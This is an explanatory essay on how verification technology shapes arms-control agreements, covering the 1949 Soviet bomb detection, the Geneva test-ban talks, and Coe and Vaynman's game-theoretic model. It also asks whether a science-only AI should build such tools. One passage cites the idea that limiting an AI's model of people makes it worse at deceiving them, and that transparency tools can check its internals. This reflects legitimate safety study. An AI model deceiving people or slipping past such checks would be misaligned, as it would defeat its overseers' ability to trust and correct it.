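# How verification technology has made agreements between rivals cheaper, and whether science-only AI should build it

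## What verification technology does, and the claim made for it

Verification technology is the equipment that states use to check whether other states are keeping an agreement. It includes seismometers, reconnaissance satellites, air samplers and laboratory instruments that sort atoms by weight. Much of it was developed for nuclear arms control between rivals who would not take each other's word.

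In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground tests legal. They could detect explosions in the banned environments from outside each other's territory, but they often could not tell an underground test from an earthquake. President Kennedy (1963), in his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, said the treaty prohibited "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police".

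Cases like this suggest that better instruments make agreements between rivals cheaper, and that rivals then reach more of them. Whether an AI built only for science and engineering would do the most good by inventing better instruments depends on how far instruments caused past agreements.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting measurements. Verification means using those measurements and any other evidence to judge whether a party is keeping the agreement. Enforcement, which no instrument does, means making a party comply or penalizing it for a breach.

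In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist at the research service of the US Congress, described how monitoring data leads to a judgement about whether a country has violated a treaty. The process starts with the treaty's wording, which defines what counts as a violation. Satellites, radars and inspectors collect data, and analysts compare the data with other sources and assess how reliable it is. Political leaders then decide whether the result amounts to a violation. Woolf calls this decision essentially political, because the wording may be vague and some doubt always remains after the analysis.

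Even good monitoring can fail to show whether countries are complying with a treaty if its wording is unclear. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each by the end of 2012, but they never agreed on which warheads to count. Inspectors were still visiting missile bases under the 1991 START agreement, but Woolf points out that their findings could not show whether either side was keeping the newer promise.

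Measurement error is another source of doubt. The 1979 SALT II treaty barred either superpower from increasing an existing missile's throw-weight, roughly the load it can carry, by more than 5 per cent. In *Verification*, a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the physicist Allan Krass supposed, as an example, that existing techniques might establish a 5 per cent change with only about 50 per cent confidence. An analyst who reported a breach on that evidence would have about an even chance of being wrong.

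Governments have therefore never asked for certainty. In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which also covered smaller breaches that might require a political response. Woolf notes that the two standards sounded much the same when officials defended particular treaties before the Senate.

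Verification technology does not by itself make anyone comply. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a state from cheating only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. Almost four decades later, in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts still called what happens after detection the fundamental question about compliance. During the Cold War, according to Woolf, many American analysts believed that the United States would catch the Soviet Union cheating and then do nothing, for lack of military means or political will. They opposed the treaties for that reason, however close the monitoring.

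### Watching from outside and visiting the site

National technical means are a state's own systems for monitoring another state without entering its territory, such as satellites, radars and distant seismometers. An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place where they suspect a breach or where a limit applies. Kennedy's administration explained in the early 1960s that a scientific team investigating a suspicious tremor would study the rocks, measure radioactivity and drill holes until it knew whether a bomb had gone off.

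Both superpowers would have flown their satellites even without arms control, because they wanted the intelligence. Inspections, by contrast, exist only where a treaty creates them, so negotiators have to bargain over each visit. A state may also take a middle course by letting a foreign seismometer stand on its soil in a sealed "black box" that transmits its readings abroad, or by handing over data about its own forces.

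Diplomats usually call remote monitoring "non-intrusive". SIPRI's book mocks this usage with the example of strangers who photograph a man's house from the air, tap his telephone, read his post and question his guests as they leave. By diplomatic custom, this is non-intrusive so long as nobody steps onto his property. States came to tolerate remote monitoring and resist on-site inspection for historical reasons, and this has shaped the agreements they sign. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, divide agreements into closed deals, which the parties check only from outside, and open deals, in which the monitored state grants access.

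### The cost of cooperation

When a state joins an agreement with a rival, the rival may cheat undetected, inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement, the checking takes money, and leaders may face opposition at home. These four burdens make up the cost of cooperation, and verification instruments do not reduce them all equally.

Verification technology helps most directly by making it harder to cheat undetected. Vaynman explains in *Enemies in Agreement* that a state that holds back while its rival secretly arms can end up worse off than if it had joined the arms race. Better monitoring makes discovery more likely. It also makes discovery earlier, which may matter as much, because a state that learns of a violation after two months has time to respond, but may not if the weapon is already in service.

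Verification technology can either reduce or increase the exposure of military secrets. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, refused to let more than a few inspectors in, and later wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position" (quoted in the introduction to Burr and Montford's 2003 collection of declassified American documents, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). An instrument reduces this exposure if it makes a visit unnecessary or reveals only whether a country is complying with the treaty. A more sensitive instrument inside a military base can increase it. Coe and Vaynman call the general problem the transparency-security trade-off: access good enough to prove compliance may also reveal military weaknesses.

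Money is probably the smallest burden of verification. Coe and Vaynman treat the budget for inspectors and equipment as negligible compared with the cost of arming, and they put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion. The main American funder of research on nuclear monitoring spends a little over $500 million a year, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021). Vaynman's book gives the expense somewhat more weight, because frequent inspections and extra satellites cost far more than an exchange of written reports. New technology can raise or lower these costs.

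Better monitoring instruments can overcome only some domestic opposition. In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that the country needed to test in every environment to stay ahead in nuclear weapons. Seismometers could not resolve that objection, because it had nothing to do with Soviet cheating. Yet the Chiefs accepted the treaty a few months later, on conditions that included better national means of monitoring it. Coe and Vaynman think domestic opposition mostly results from inadequate inspections. They argue that hawks object because the other side refuses inspections thorough enough to satisfy them, and that even a believer in superiority should want it at the lowest price. The Chiefs' argument of April 1963 fits that account poorly, because they valued the tests themselves.

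### Isotopes, seismic waves and yield

Isotopes are atoms of the same element that differ in weight because they have different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, so dust with a much larger share of it is evidence that someone has enriched uranium. Nuclear explosions also create isotopes that hardly occur in nature, and American scientists found them in air samples after the first Soviet bomb test in 1949.

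Earthquakes and explosions both send vibrations, called seismic waves, through the ground. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slip past each other. As a result, they produce different mixtures of waves that squeeze the rock and waves that shake it sideways. This difference is hard to detect in a weak signal.

Yield is the energy a nuclear explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons and a megaton is a million. An American test at Bikini atoll in 1954 yielded about 15 megatons, almost double the prediction, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water*. Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground test from the strength of its seismic waves, which are stronger when the same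 bomb explodes in hard rock than in loose, dry ground.

Every instrument has a detection threshold, the smallest event or quantity it can reliably detect. Engineers can often lower it, but a more sensitive system also picks up more harmless events. Analysts then have to distinguish real violations from earthquakes, mining blasts and equipment faults. A government that acts on a false alarm may wreck the agreement it meant to protect.

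### Science-only AI and the adoption gap

A science-only AI is one that developers train and use only for science and engineering, and that has no model of people or of itself. The idea comes from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, who called it "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train the system on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that it represents nothing outside those problems. Hubinger's main reason was safety, because a system with no detailed picture of human behaviour should be much worse at tricking people. Today's leading general-purpose models learn from human writing on almost every subject, so they are not science-only.

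*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) later proposed a system with a confusingly similar name, "Scientist AI". It has no goals of its own, but it does reason about people, because it has to distinguish the truth from people's lies and mistakes.

People would have to adopt whatever a science-only AI discovered. The adoption gap is the distance between a technical result and its use. A result changes nothing until somebody builds the instrument, trusts it and writes it into an agreement. Two American-Soviet treaties of the 1970s on underground explosions show how wide the gap can be. The science was ready, and the signed treaties provided for an exchange of geological and seismic data that would have helped each side interpret the other's explosions. But the exchange could not begin before ratification. The United States had still not ratified either treaty by 1985, and SIPRI's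 book of that year listed these provisions as untested.

A science-only AI is badly placed to close this gap. It could improve the seismometer, but by design it knows nothing of senators.

### The claim and four tests

This section examines the claim that a science-only AI could matter most by developing verification tools. The claim is attractive because distrust between states is a political problem that sometimes has a technical part. An AI without any model of people cannot reassure a general, but it might design a sensor that detects smaller explosions. If the general objected that small explosions would go unnoticed, the sensor would weaken that objection without the AI having to persuade anyone. Hubinger did not make this claim. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* gives protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major illnesses as examples, and verification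 tools would have to matter more than those for the claim to hold.

The historical evidence for this claim can be read in more than one way. Woolf writes that arms control agreements became more common because remote monitoring had become good enough to give the parties confidence. But Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, a period that begins long before satellites or seismic networks, and some of them rely on little more than self-reporting. She argues that political upheaval inside a state makes its rival less sure of its intentions. A rival that had expected only cheating may then risk an agreement, provided that it comes with heavy monitoring. In her account, political change creates the opportunity for agreements, some of which also depend on monitoring technology.

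Writing in SIPRI's book when several treaties had stalled, Krass observed that some states' demands for verifiability had stayed well ahead of technical progress. Better instruments may never be enough if states demand more whenever the instruments improve.

Four tests help to separate the cases in which an instrument changed an agreement from those in which it merely happened to be there.

1. Did the instrument come before the agreement? Equipment that states developed only after signing cannot have shown them that a breach would come to light, although the prospect of it may have helped.

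2. Did the agreement's terms follow what the instrument could detect? A limit that sits exactly at a detection threshold is strong evidence of influence, unless something else explains the same line. In 1963 something else partly did: the public feared fallout, and underground tests released far less of it.

3. Did similar talks fail without the instrument? Coe and Vaynman use comparisons of this kind. They set an unsuccessful American proposal of the 1960s to freeze missile numbers beside the SALT I agreements of 1972, which the same two rivals concluded once they could count each other's missiles from outside. Such pairs are never perfect, because years pass between the two negotiations and leaders change.

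4. Did the agreement last? If monitoring was holding it up, it should survive a change of government or a bad year in relations. An agreement that collapses as soon as goodwill runs out was probably resting on goodwill. A collapse after a proven violation is different, because there the instruments worked and enforcement was missing.

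## Why better detection can make an agreement possible, and when it cannot

Rivals keep an arms agreement if each expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Better detection makes secret cheating less attractive, so it can turn an agreement that would have been too risky into one worth signing. Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model of this reasoning gives an exact condition for how good the monitoring has to be. The model also helps explain why better detection sometimes doesn't help, which can happen when the rivals gain too little from agreeing or the monitoring reveals too much besides compliance.

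### How the model works

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory or influence. B may arm, and A watches B. At the start of each period, A either acts against B or offers it a share of what they are disputing. Acting against B may mean war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up. Coe and Vaynman treat these alike because each protects A's position at some loss to A.

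B decides whether to let monitors in, and then accepts or rejects the offer. If it accepts, it also decides whether to spend money trying to develop a new weapon. If the attempt fails, B has to pay again in the next period for another chance. If it succeeds, A learns of the weapon at once, because B wants to use it in bargaining. From then on, A has to make larger offers to avoid a conflict.

Monitoring matters while B is still trying. The detection probability is the chance that A receives a warning after an unsuccessful attempt by B. It is above zero even if B admits no inspectors, because A has satellites, spies and other means of detection.

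Without an agreement, B arms, and A either tolerates it or fights back. Both outcomes waste resources. Under an agreement, B does not arm, and in return A offers it a more generous share. If A catches B cheating, A stops making the generous offers, and the two states permanently return to behaving as they would have without an agreement. A has to carry out this punishment itself.

### The condition for a closed deal

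In a closed deal, A relies entirely on what it can detect from outside. Coe and Vaynman prove that such a deal is possible if, and only if,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols have these meanings:

- δ (delta) is the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient state has a high δ.
- λ (lambda) is the chance that one period of secret arming produces the weapon.
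- τ (tau) is the chance that A detects an attempt that has failed.
- S is what the two states together gain from having the agreement rather than none.
- k is what one period's attempt costs B.
- W is what B can expect to get once it has the weapon.
- V is what B can expect to get once A has caught it and the agreement is over.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gain from success, discounted because it comes a period later, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what B risks losing. B loses its reward if the weapon appears, with probability λ, or if the attempt fails and A detects it, with probability τ(1 − λ). S is the largest reward A can offer without making itself worse off than it would be with no agreement.

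### A worked example

Take some invented numbers: δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1 and W − V = 5. B's temptation is then −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 5, or 0.375, and the condition becomes

0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × S ≥ 0.375

If S is 1, τ has to be at least about 0.33, so A must catch roughly one failed attempt in three. If S is 0.5, τ has to be at least about 0.77. If S is 0.3, τ would have to be 1.35, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so even a perfect sensor would not make B keep that agreement.

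Suppose engineers improve A's sensor so that τ rises from 0.3 to 0.4. With S at 1, a previously impossible agreement becomes possible. With S at 0.5 or 0.3, nothing changes. A better sensor can make up for inadequate detection, but it cannot create a shared gain. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) likewise writes that verification of proposed AI agreements cannot "manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

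The example sets S freely to show how much depends on it, but in the model S follows from what the two states would do without an agreement. Coe and Vaynman's appendix implies that if A would tolerate B's arming, S equals k/[1 − δ(1 − λ)], which is B's expected spending on attempts until one succeeds. With the numbers above, S is about 0.69 and τ has to be about 0.52. If A would fight or join an arms race instead, S is the value that the conflict would destroy. Other things being equal, rivals who face a more destructive conflict can therefore reach an agreement with weaker sensors.

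How quickly A gets its readings also matters. In the hopeless case, with S at 0.3, B has a whole period to try for the weapon before A can respond. If A receives readings ten times as often, each period is a tenth as long, both λ and k fall to 0.01, and a detection probability of about 0.12 per period is enough. A mediocre sensor that reports quickly can therefore make a deal possible when a perfect but slow one could not. Coe and Vaynman conclude that some level of monitoring would always be enough for a deal if it gave away no military secrets. The hopeless case seems to contradict this, but their proof assumes very short periods, in which one attempt costs little and rarely succeeds.

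If S were zero, however, even the fastest sensor would not help. S is never zero in the model, because arming costs money and adds nothing to what the two states divide. But real governments may want a weapon for reasons unrelated to A, such as fear of a third country.

The terms of an agreement also affect how much monitoring it needs, so changing the limit it sets can sometimes help more than improving the sensor. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a technically advanced state that promises to have no more than a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one that promises to have none, because a few hidden bombs matter less to a state that already has a hundred. In the worked example, halving the gain from cheating, from 5 to 2.5, cuts the necessary τ from 0.77 to 0.21 when S is 0.5.

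In the basic model only B can arm, but both superpowers could cheat. The appendix covers this case, in which the gain from the agreement has to outweigh both states' temptations to cheat at once. If both states have the numbers in the example and S is 1, each needs a detection probability of about 0.77 instead of 0.33. S would probably be larger as well, since the agreement would save both states the cost of arming.

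In Coe and Vaynman's account, satellites raised τ between the failed missile freeze of 1964 and the SALT I agreements of 1972.

### Open deals and the transparency-security trade-off

If A cannot detect enough from outside, B can help by admitting inspectors, reporting data or allowing flights over its territory. This help makes the deal open and raises τ. If B's only worry were being accused of cheating, it would have good reason to help, because the agreement leaves it better off.

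But inspectors may also find out where B keeps its aircraft or how little ammunition it has. This knowledge would help A in a war or an arms race, and A might prefer to use it rather than keep the agreement. B can foresee this and refuse to admit the inspectors. An open deal therefore has to let A see enough to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A is tempted to exploit what it has learned.

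In the case where S is 0.5 and τ has to reach 0.77, A's satellites might provide a τ of only 0.5, so inspections would have to supply the rest. If B could allow a τ of up to 0.85 before A became dangerous, any level between 0.77 and 0.85 would support a deal. If B could allow only 0.7, no level would, and the two states would keep arming even though both would prefer an agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this a severe transparency-security trade-off.

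How much inspections expose a state depends partly on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that nuclear bombs need, with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without visiting many other sites. Building a bomb takes less space and can look like work on ordinary explosives, so inspectors might need access to many military bases. Inspections also expose some states more than others. They reveal much more about a country whose army runs the factories and whose government hides the state of its economy than about one with privately owned factories and a free press, which rivals can already read.

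A state may therefore refuse inspectors even though it is not cheating. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspection partly because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Coe and Vaynman similarly think that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s to protect Saddam Hussein's rule rather than hidden weapons. A rival sees only the refusal and may well take it as a sign of guilt.

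Technology can ease the trade-off without making anyone's instruments more sensitive. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for instance, American inspectors at a Soviet factory used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. States can also have a neutral organization do the monitoring and report only whether a country is complying. That works only if both sides believe that the organization is honest and that the other side's spies have not infiltrated it.

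Coe and Vaynman found substantial evidence of the trade-off in records from Iraq, from talks between the world wars and from the Cold War. The CIA, for example, noted in a 1951 report that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would expose more American secrets. Yet the severity of the trade-off is difficult to measure separately from the result of the talks. Officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons have an incentive to complain about spies, and the records do not always show whether their opposition or their concern about spying came first. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

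### When better monitoring is also better spying

Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that, because of this trade-off, advances in monitoring do not always help arms control. She proposes judging a new technology by how it affects what states can monitor on their own, how far it lets them demonstrate control over the information collected, and how it affects concealment.

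The first effect favours agreement most. A better satellite can make inspections unnecessary. It can also help A find targets, but A has that information whether or not B signs, so that risk gives B little reason to refuse.

Control over what the instrument records matters once it is inside B's territory. A drone might replace a team of inspectors, but B would want to know whether it had also photographed the hangar next door. An instrument that records only one measurement, and that B's own engineers can take apart and check, would be easier to accept than a more powerful one that records everything.

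Concealment makes monitoring harder. Vaynman applies her framework to small satellites, drones, AI and 3D printing. If 3D printing let a state make weapon parts in many ordinary workshops instead of a few large factories, A would need better sensors just to keep τ the same.

Daley adds that these problems can make one another worse. A state that fears what its rival will infer from the data hands over less of it. The rival then has more doubt and asks for more access, which increases the original fear. Better analysis may not stop this cycle, because it reveals more from the same data, both about compliance and about everything else. A stronger monitor can therefore leave less room for agreement. No state has yet accepted the limits on AI training that Daley discusses, so the argument rests on the model and on earlier arms control, not on experience with such an agreement.

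### False alarms and domestic politics

In Coe and Vaynman's model, A may miss an attempt to arm, but it never receives a false warning. They say that a modest number of false alarms would not change the nature of their results, although more of them would make a deal harder to sustain. The effect can be large. In the earlier example with S at 1, τ had to be 0.33 without false alarms. If A's instrument gives a false warning in 5 per cent of the periods in which B is complying, and any warning ends the agreement for good, the agreement is worth about half as much because it will probably not last, and the necessary τ rises to about 0.80. With false alarms in 10 per cent of those periods, no sensor is good enough.

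These figures depend on a harsh rule. Real governments can investigate a warning before acting on it, and an on-site inspection after a suspicious tremor would let them do that.

The formula also uses a simplified punishment, in which A and B permanently return to having no agreement after a breach. But both would gain by forgiving the breach and starting again. If B expects forgiveness, the threat is weaker, and a good sensor deters less than the formula suggests. The formula therefore leaves open Iklé's question about what happens after detection.

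The model also leaves out domestic politics. It assumes that each state is a single decision-maker and that both sides know τ. In practice, people within a government disagree about how well their instruments work and how much risk to accept. SIPRI's 1985 book points out that outsiders can rarely settle such disputes, because much of the information is secret and the techniques are complex. An opponent of an agreement can describe an unlikely way of cheating and demand that the monitors be able to catch it. The necessary τ then depends on who wins the domestic argument as well as on B's temptation to cheat.

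### Laboratory tests

Researchers can test part of this reasoning more cleanly with experiments than with history, because they can change the quality of the monitoring and keep the rest of the game the same. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, recruited 240 undergraduates at Ohio State University to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In this game each player earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both cheat than if both cooperate. Each player received 25 points per round if both cooperated and 16 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater received 28 and the partner 15. After every round the game had a one in ten chance of ending.

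In the main versions, both players saw the same number after each round. It was 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had cheated and 16 if both had cheated, plus a random error. Aoyagi and Fréchette varied the size of this error from zero up, and in one version they showed no number. The table gives average earnings on a scale where 0 is what players earn if both always cheat and 1 is what they earn if both always cooperate. The last column gives the most that two players following the same strategy could earn if each always acted in their own interest.

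| Monitoring | Standard deviation of the error | Average earnings | Theoretical maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.845 | 1 |
| Low noise | 1.4 | 0.774 | 0.948 |
| Medium noise | 5.7 | 0.695 | 0.486 |
| High noise | 14.1 | 0.467 | 0 |
| No number shown | – | 0.270 | 0 |

Earnings fell at every step as the monitoring got worse, as the theory predicts. Players began with similar results in all versions, but with experience they learned to cooperate where the monitoring was good and to cheat where it was poor. The theory was less successful at predicting the amount of cooperation. Players did worse than they could have with good monitoring, and better than the theory predicted with bad monitoring. Some of the cooperation did not depend on detection, since players who changed partners after every round still averaged 0.418.

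*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) describes a later experiment that also varied who saw the evidence. With perfect monitoring, each player learned what the other had done. In the other two versions, the reading of each player's action was wrong 10 per cent of the time. Under public monitoring both players saw both readings, while under private monitoring each saw only the reading of the other's action. States that rely on secret intelligence are closer to the private version, and states that share a network of seismometers are closer to the public one.

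In the 2015 working paper on this experiment, Aoyagi and colleagues reported results for 206 participants at New York University. Errors in one reading out of ten did not reduce cooperation in the last four games. Players cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds under perfect monitoring, 46 per cent under private monitoring, and 58 per cent under public monitoring, where both players saw the same readings.

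The likely reason is that players became more forgiving of bad news when they knew it might be false. After cooperating and then seeing a reading that the other had cheated, they cooperated again 41 per cent of the time under perfect monitoring and 55 per cent under public monitoring. This patience was sensible, because by the paper's calculation two players who gave up for good at the first bad reading would have kept only about 37 per cent of the possible gains under public monitoring. False alarms wreck the agreement in the worked example, but they do much less harm when players wait for a second warning.

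Small errors reduced earnings in the first experiment but did not reduce cooperation in the second. One difference is that the number in the first experiment did not show who had cheated, while each reading in the second referred to one player. Aoyagi and colleagues note that other experiments have also given mixed results, and suggest that much depends on the form of monitoring. Even with perfect monitoring, more than half of the choices in the second experiment were uncooperative.

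The students' behavior shows that people respond to the kind of incentives the model describes and can cope with imperfect evidence, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be between governments. The participants earned about $20 to $48, and a player whose partner cheated lost a few points and could respond in the next round. A state whose rival secretly builds a decisive weapon may not get the chance to respond. The players also knew the payoffs and the error rate, which governments have to estimate and argue about.

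The experiments most resemble a closed deal, in which the quality of the monitoring is already fixed. The researchers decided what each player would see, and the players had no military secrets, so they never had to choose between proving their honesty and showing a rival where to attack.

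## The test-ban talks and the treaty of 1963

In September 1949, American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet nuclear explosion. The detection was a technical success, but it sped up the arms race and led to no agreement. In 1963, similar methods let the superpowers ban tests in the atmosphere without inspecting each other. Their scientists and diplomats had spent five years trying to ban underground tests as well.

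### Bomb debris in 1949

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter ones called fission products. Many are radioactive, and the wind carries them away as fine dust. By 1949 American weather planes based in Alaska were flying regular routes to Japan and the North Pole with paper filters that trapped this dust. Ground crews checked the filters with radiation counters.

On 3 September a filter flown for three hours over the North Pacific gave 85 counts a minute. The Air Force investigated any reading above 50 and had traced all 111 earlier alerts to natural causes. According to the official history by Northrup and Rock, a second filter from the same plane gave 153 counts, and 92 special flights over the next two weeks brought back more than 500 radioactive samples.

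Radioactivity alone did not prove that a bomb had gone off, so chemists at Tracerlab, a small Boston company, dissolved the filters and separated the fission products to find out when they had formed. Each product decays at its own known rate. Barium-140, for example, loses half its atoms in about 13 days, and zirconium-95 in about 64. Thirteen days after an explosion, the ratio of barium to zirconium has dropped by a little over 40 per cent, so a chemist can work out the date from the ratio. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* calls such dates "radioactive birthdays". A reactor makes fission products over months, but a bomb makes them all at once, so products that share a date must have come from a bomb.

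The samples also contained both plutonium and uranium, which pointed to a plutonium bomb with a uranium shell. Navy scientists reached a similar date from rainwater that had run off an aluminium roof in Alaska. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford recall in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* that their report put the explosion no earlier than 24 August. The Air Force settled on 26 to 29 August, and the true date was the 29th. Invention & Technology credits Tracerlab with getting within an hour of the explosion, but the official conclusions gave a range of days.

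The detection system was ready only just in time. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, had doubted that anyone could collect debris from a thousand miles away. While the chemists were analyzing the samples, a military review panel recommended cutting the detection budget.

On 23 September President Truman announced that "an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." (*Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, 1949). Soviet leaders had kept the test secret to avoid giving Washington a reason to speed up its own weapons work, according to the historian Burr (2009). Washington did speed up its work early in 1950, when Truman ordered development of the hydrogen bomb. In April a government report, NSC 68, prompted partly by the Soviet test, called for a massive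 increase in military spending. The bomb caused this reaction, but the filters made it come sooner. Talks on international control of atomic energy had already failed, so there was no agreement for the discovery to support.

### The Geneva experts and the earthquake problem

The United States and the Soviet Union returned to negotiations because of fallout. In 1954 debris from the American test at Bikini contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew, and scientists began to warn of cancers and genetic damage around the world. The United States wanted a monitoring system before any ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. To resolve this, President Eisenhower proposed that scientists first work out whether monitoring was possible. Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political question, but he agreed.

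The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Delegates from four Western and four Eastern countries had little trouble agreeing on how to detect explosions in the air and the oceans. Underground explosions were much harder, and the experts had data from only one, the 1.7-kiloton American test Rainier of September 1957, which was the first to keep all its debris underground. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no seismometer more than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away had detected Rainier. When scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on one recording from Alaska. But Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the same day's recording shows many other wiggles of about the same size.

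The experts accepted only one way of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward on every side, so the ground at every distant seismometer should first move up, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. To apply this rule, analysts needed a clear first movement at five or more well-placed stations. Identifying smaller explosions required more closely spaced stations.

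The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more, and the conference agreed. About 15 to 20 of the posts would have been in the Soviet Union, each with a staff of 30 or more.

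The experts estimated that the other 10 per cent, between 20 earthquakes a year (the Soviet figure) and 100 (the American one), would look just like a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reported that they would have to search 40 to 80 square miles each time, because the instruments could not fix the location more precisely. The West wanted an inspection after every unidentified event, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

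*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* includes a surprisingly hopeful American account of the conference, by Scoville. The Soviet scientists had accepted foreign observers on sampling flights, manned posts on Soviet soil and, in principle, inspection. They had also pressed for a system sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton tests, which would be odd if their government planned to cheat. Scoville concluded that the Soviet government was not planning to do so.

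### How new data overturned the agreement

In October 1958 the United States carried out the Hardtack II tests in Nevada. Only two of the underground explosions, at about 5 and 19 kilotons, gave seismic data good enough to check the Geneva figures. In January 1959 American diplomats told their Soviet counterparts that the agreed network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five.

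There were two reasons for this. The explosions had produced weaker waves than expected, so a five-kiloton test resembled a smaller, and therefore more common, earthquake. Seismologists also found the first movement of the ground harder to read, and now wanted it to be three times as strong as the background noise instead of twice. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year could pass for a five-kiloton explosion, rather than 20 to 100. Between 100 and 500 of them would be in the Soviet Union and China. If each one required an inspection, foreign teams would be travelling around the Soviet Union all year.

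Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. They finally sent their seismologists to discuss it in November and December 1959, and the two sides drew different lines through almost the same points. The lines relate a test's yield Y, in kilotons, to its seismic magnitude M, a scale on which each whole step means waves ten times larger:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

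The American and Soviet formulas nearly agree for a 20-kiloton explosion, giving magnitudes of 4.95 and 5.07. For one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. About 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were at least as strong as a one-kiloton test by the American formula, and about 3,000 by the Soviet one. The dispute was widest for small explosions, where there was least evidence. A formula published in 1981 for the same test site gives 3.92 at one kiloton, almost halfway between the two.

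The choice of data explains part of the gap. Seismic stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion receive weak signals, because a layer deep in the Earth bends the waves away from them. Soviet scientists left these stations out, which raised the estimated magnitudes, and the Americans kept them in. Both readings were defensible because there was data from so few explosions. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found that every scientist at the talks sided with his own government, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was a good idea. Barth saw no reason in the transcripts to think that either side was arguing in bad faith.

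Later evidence favored the Soviet position on the most important question. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that roughly zero Soviet and Chinese earthquakes a year could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion, rather than 100 to 500. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes there were and underestimated what a good network could detect. Richards and Zavales calculate that the Geneva network, which nobody built, would have been about ten times as sensitive as the United States was asking for in 1963.

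### Decoupling

Early in 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter presented a second problem. When a bomb explodes in close contact with rock, it crushes and permanently deforms the rock, and much of its energy goes into seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is lower, so the rock springs back instead of breaking and the waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that this effect, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton explosion.

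Other estimates were lower. In March 1959, a government panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of about ten was more likely. Small experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 confirmed the effect, but it was weaker than Latter's maximum. Romney was still using a factor of 200 before Congress in 1963. A 2012 National Academies report gave the largest recorded reduction as a factor of 70, in salt, and estimated 20 to 40 for harder rock (cited in Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

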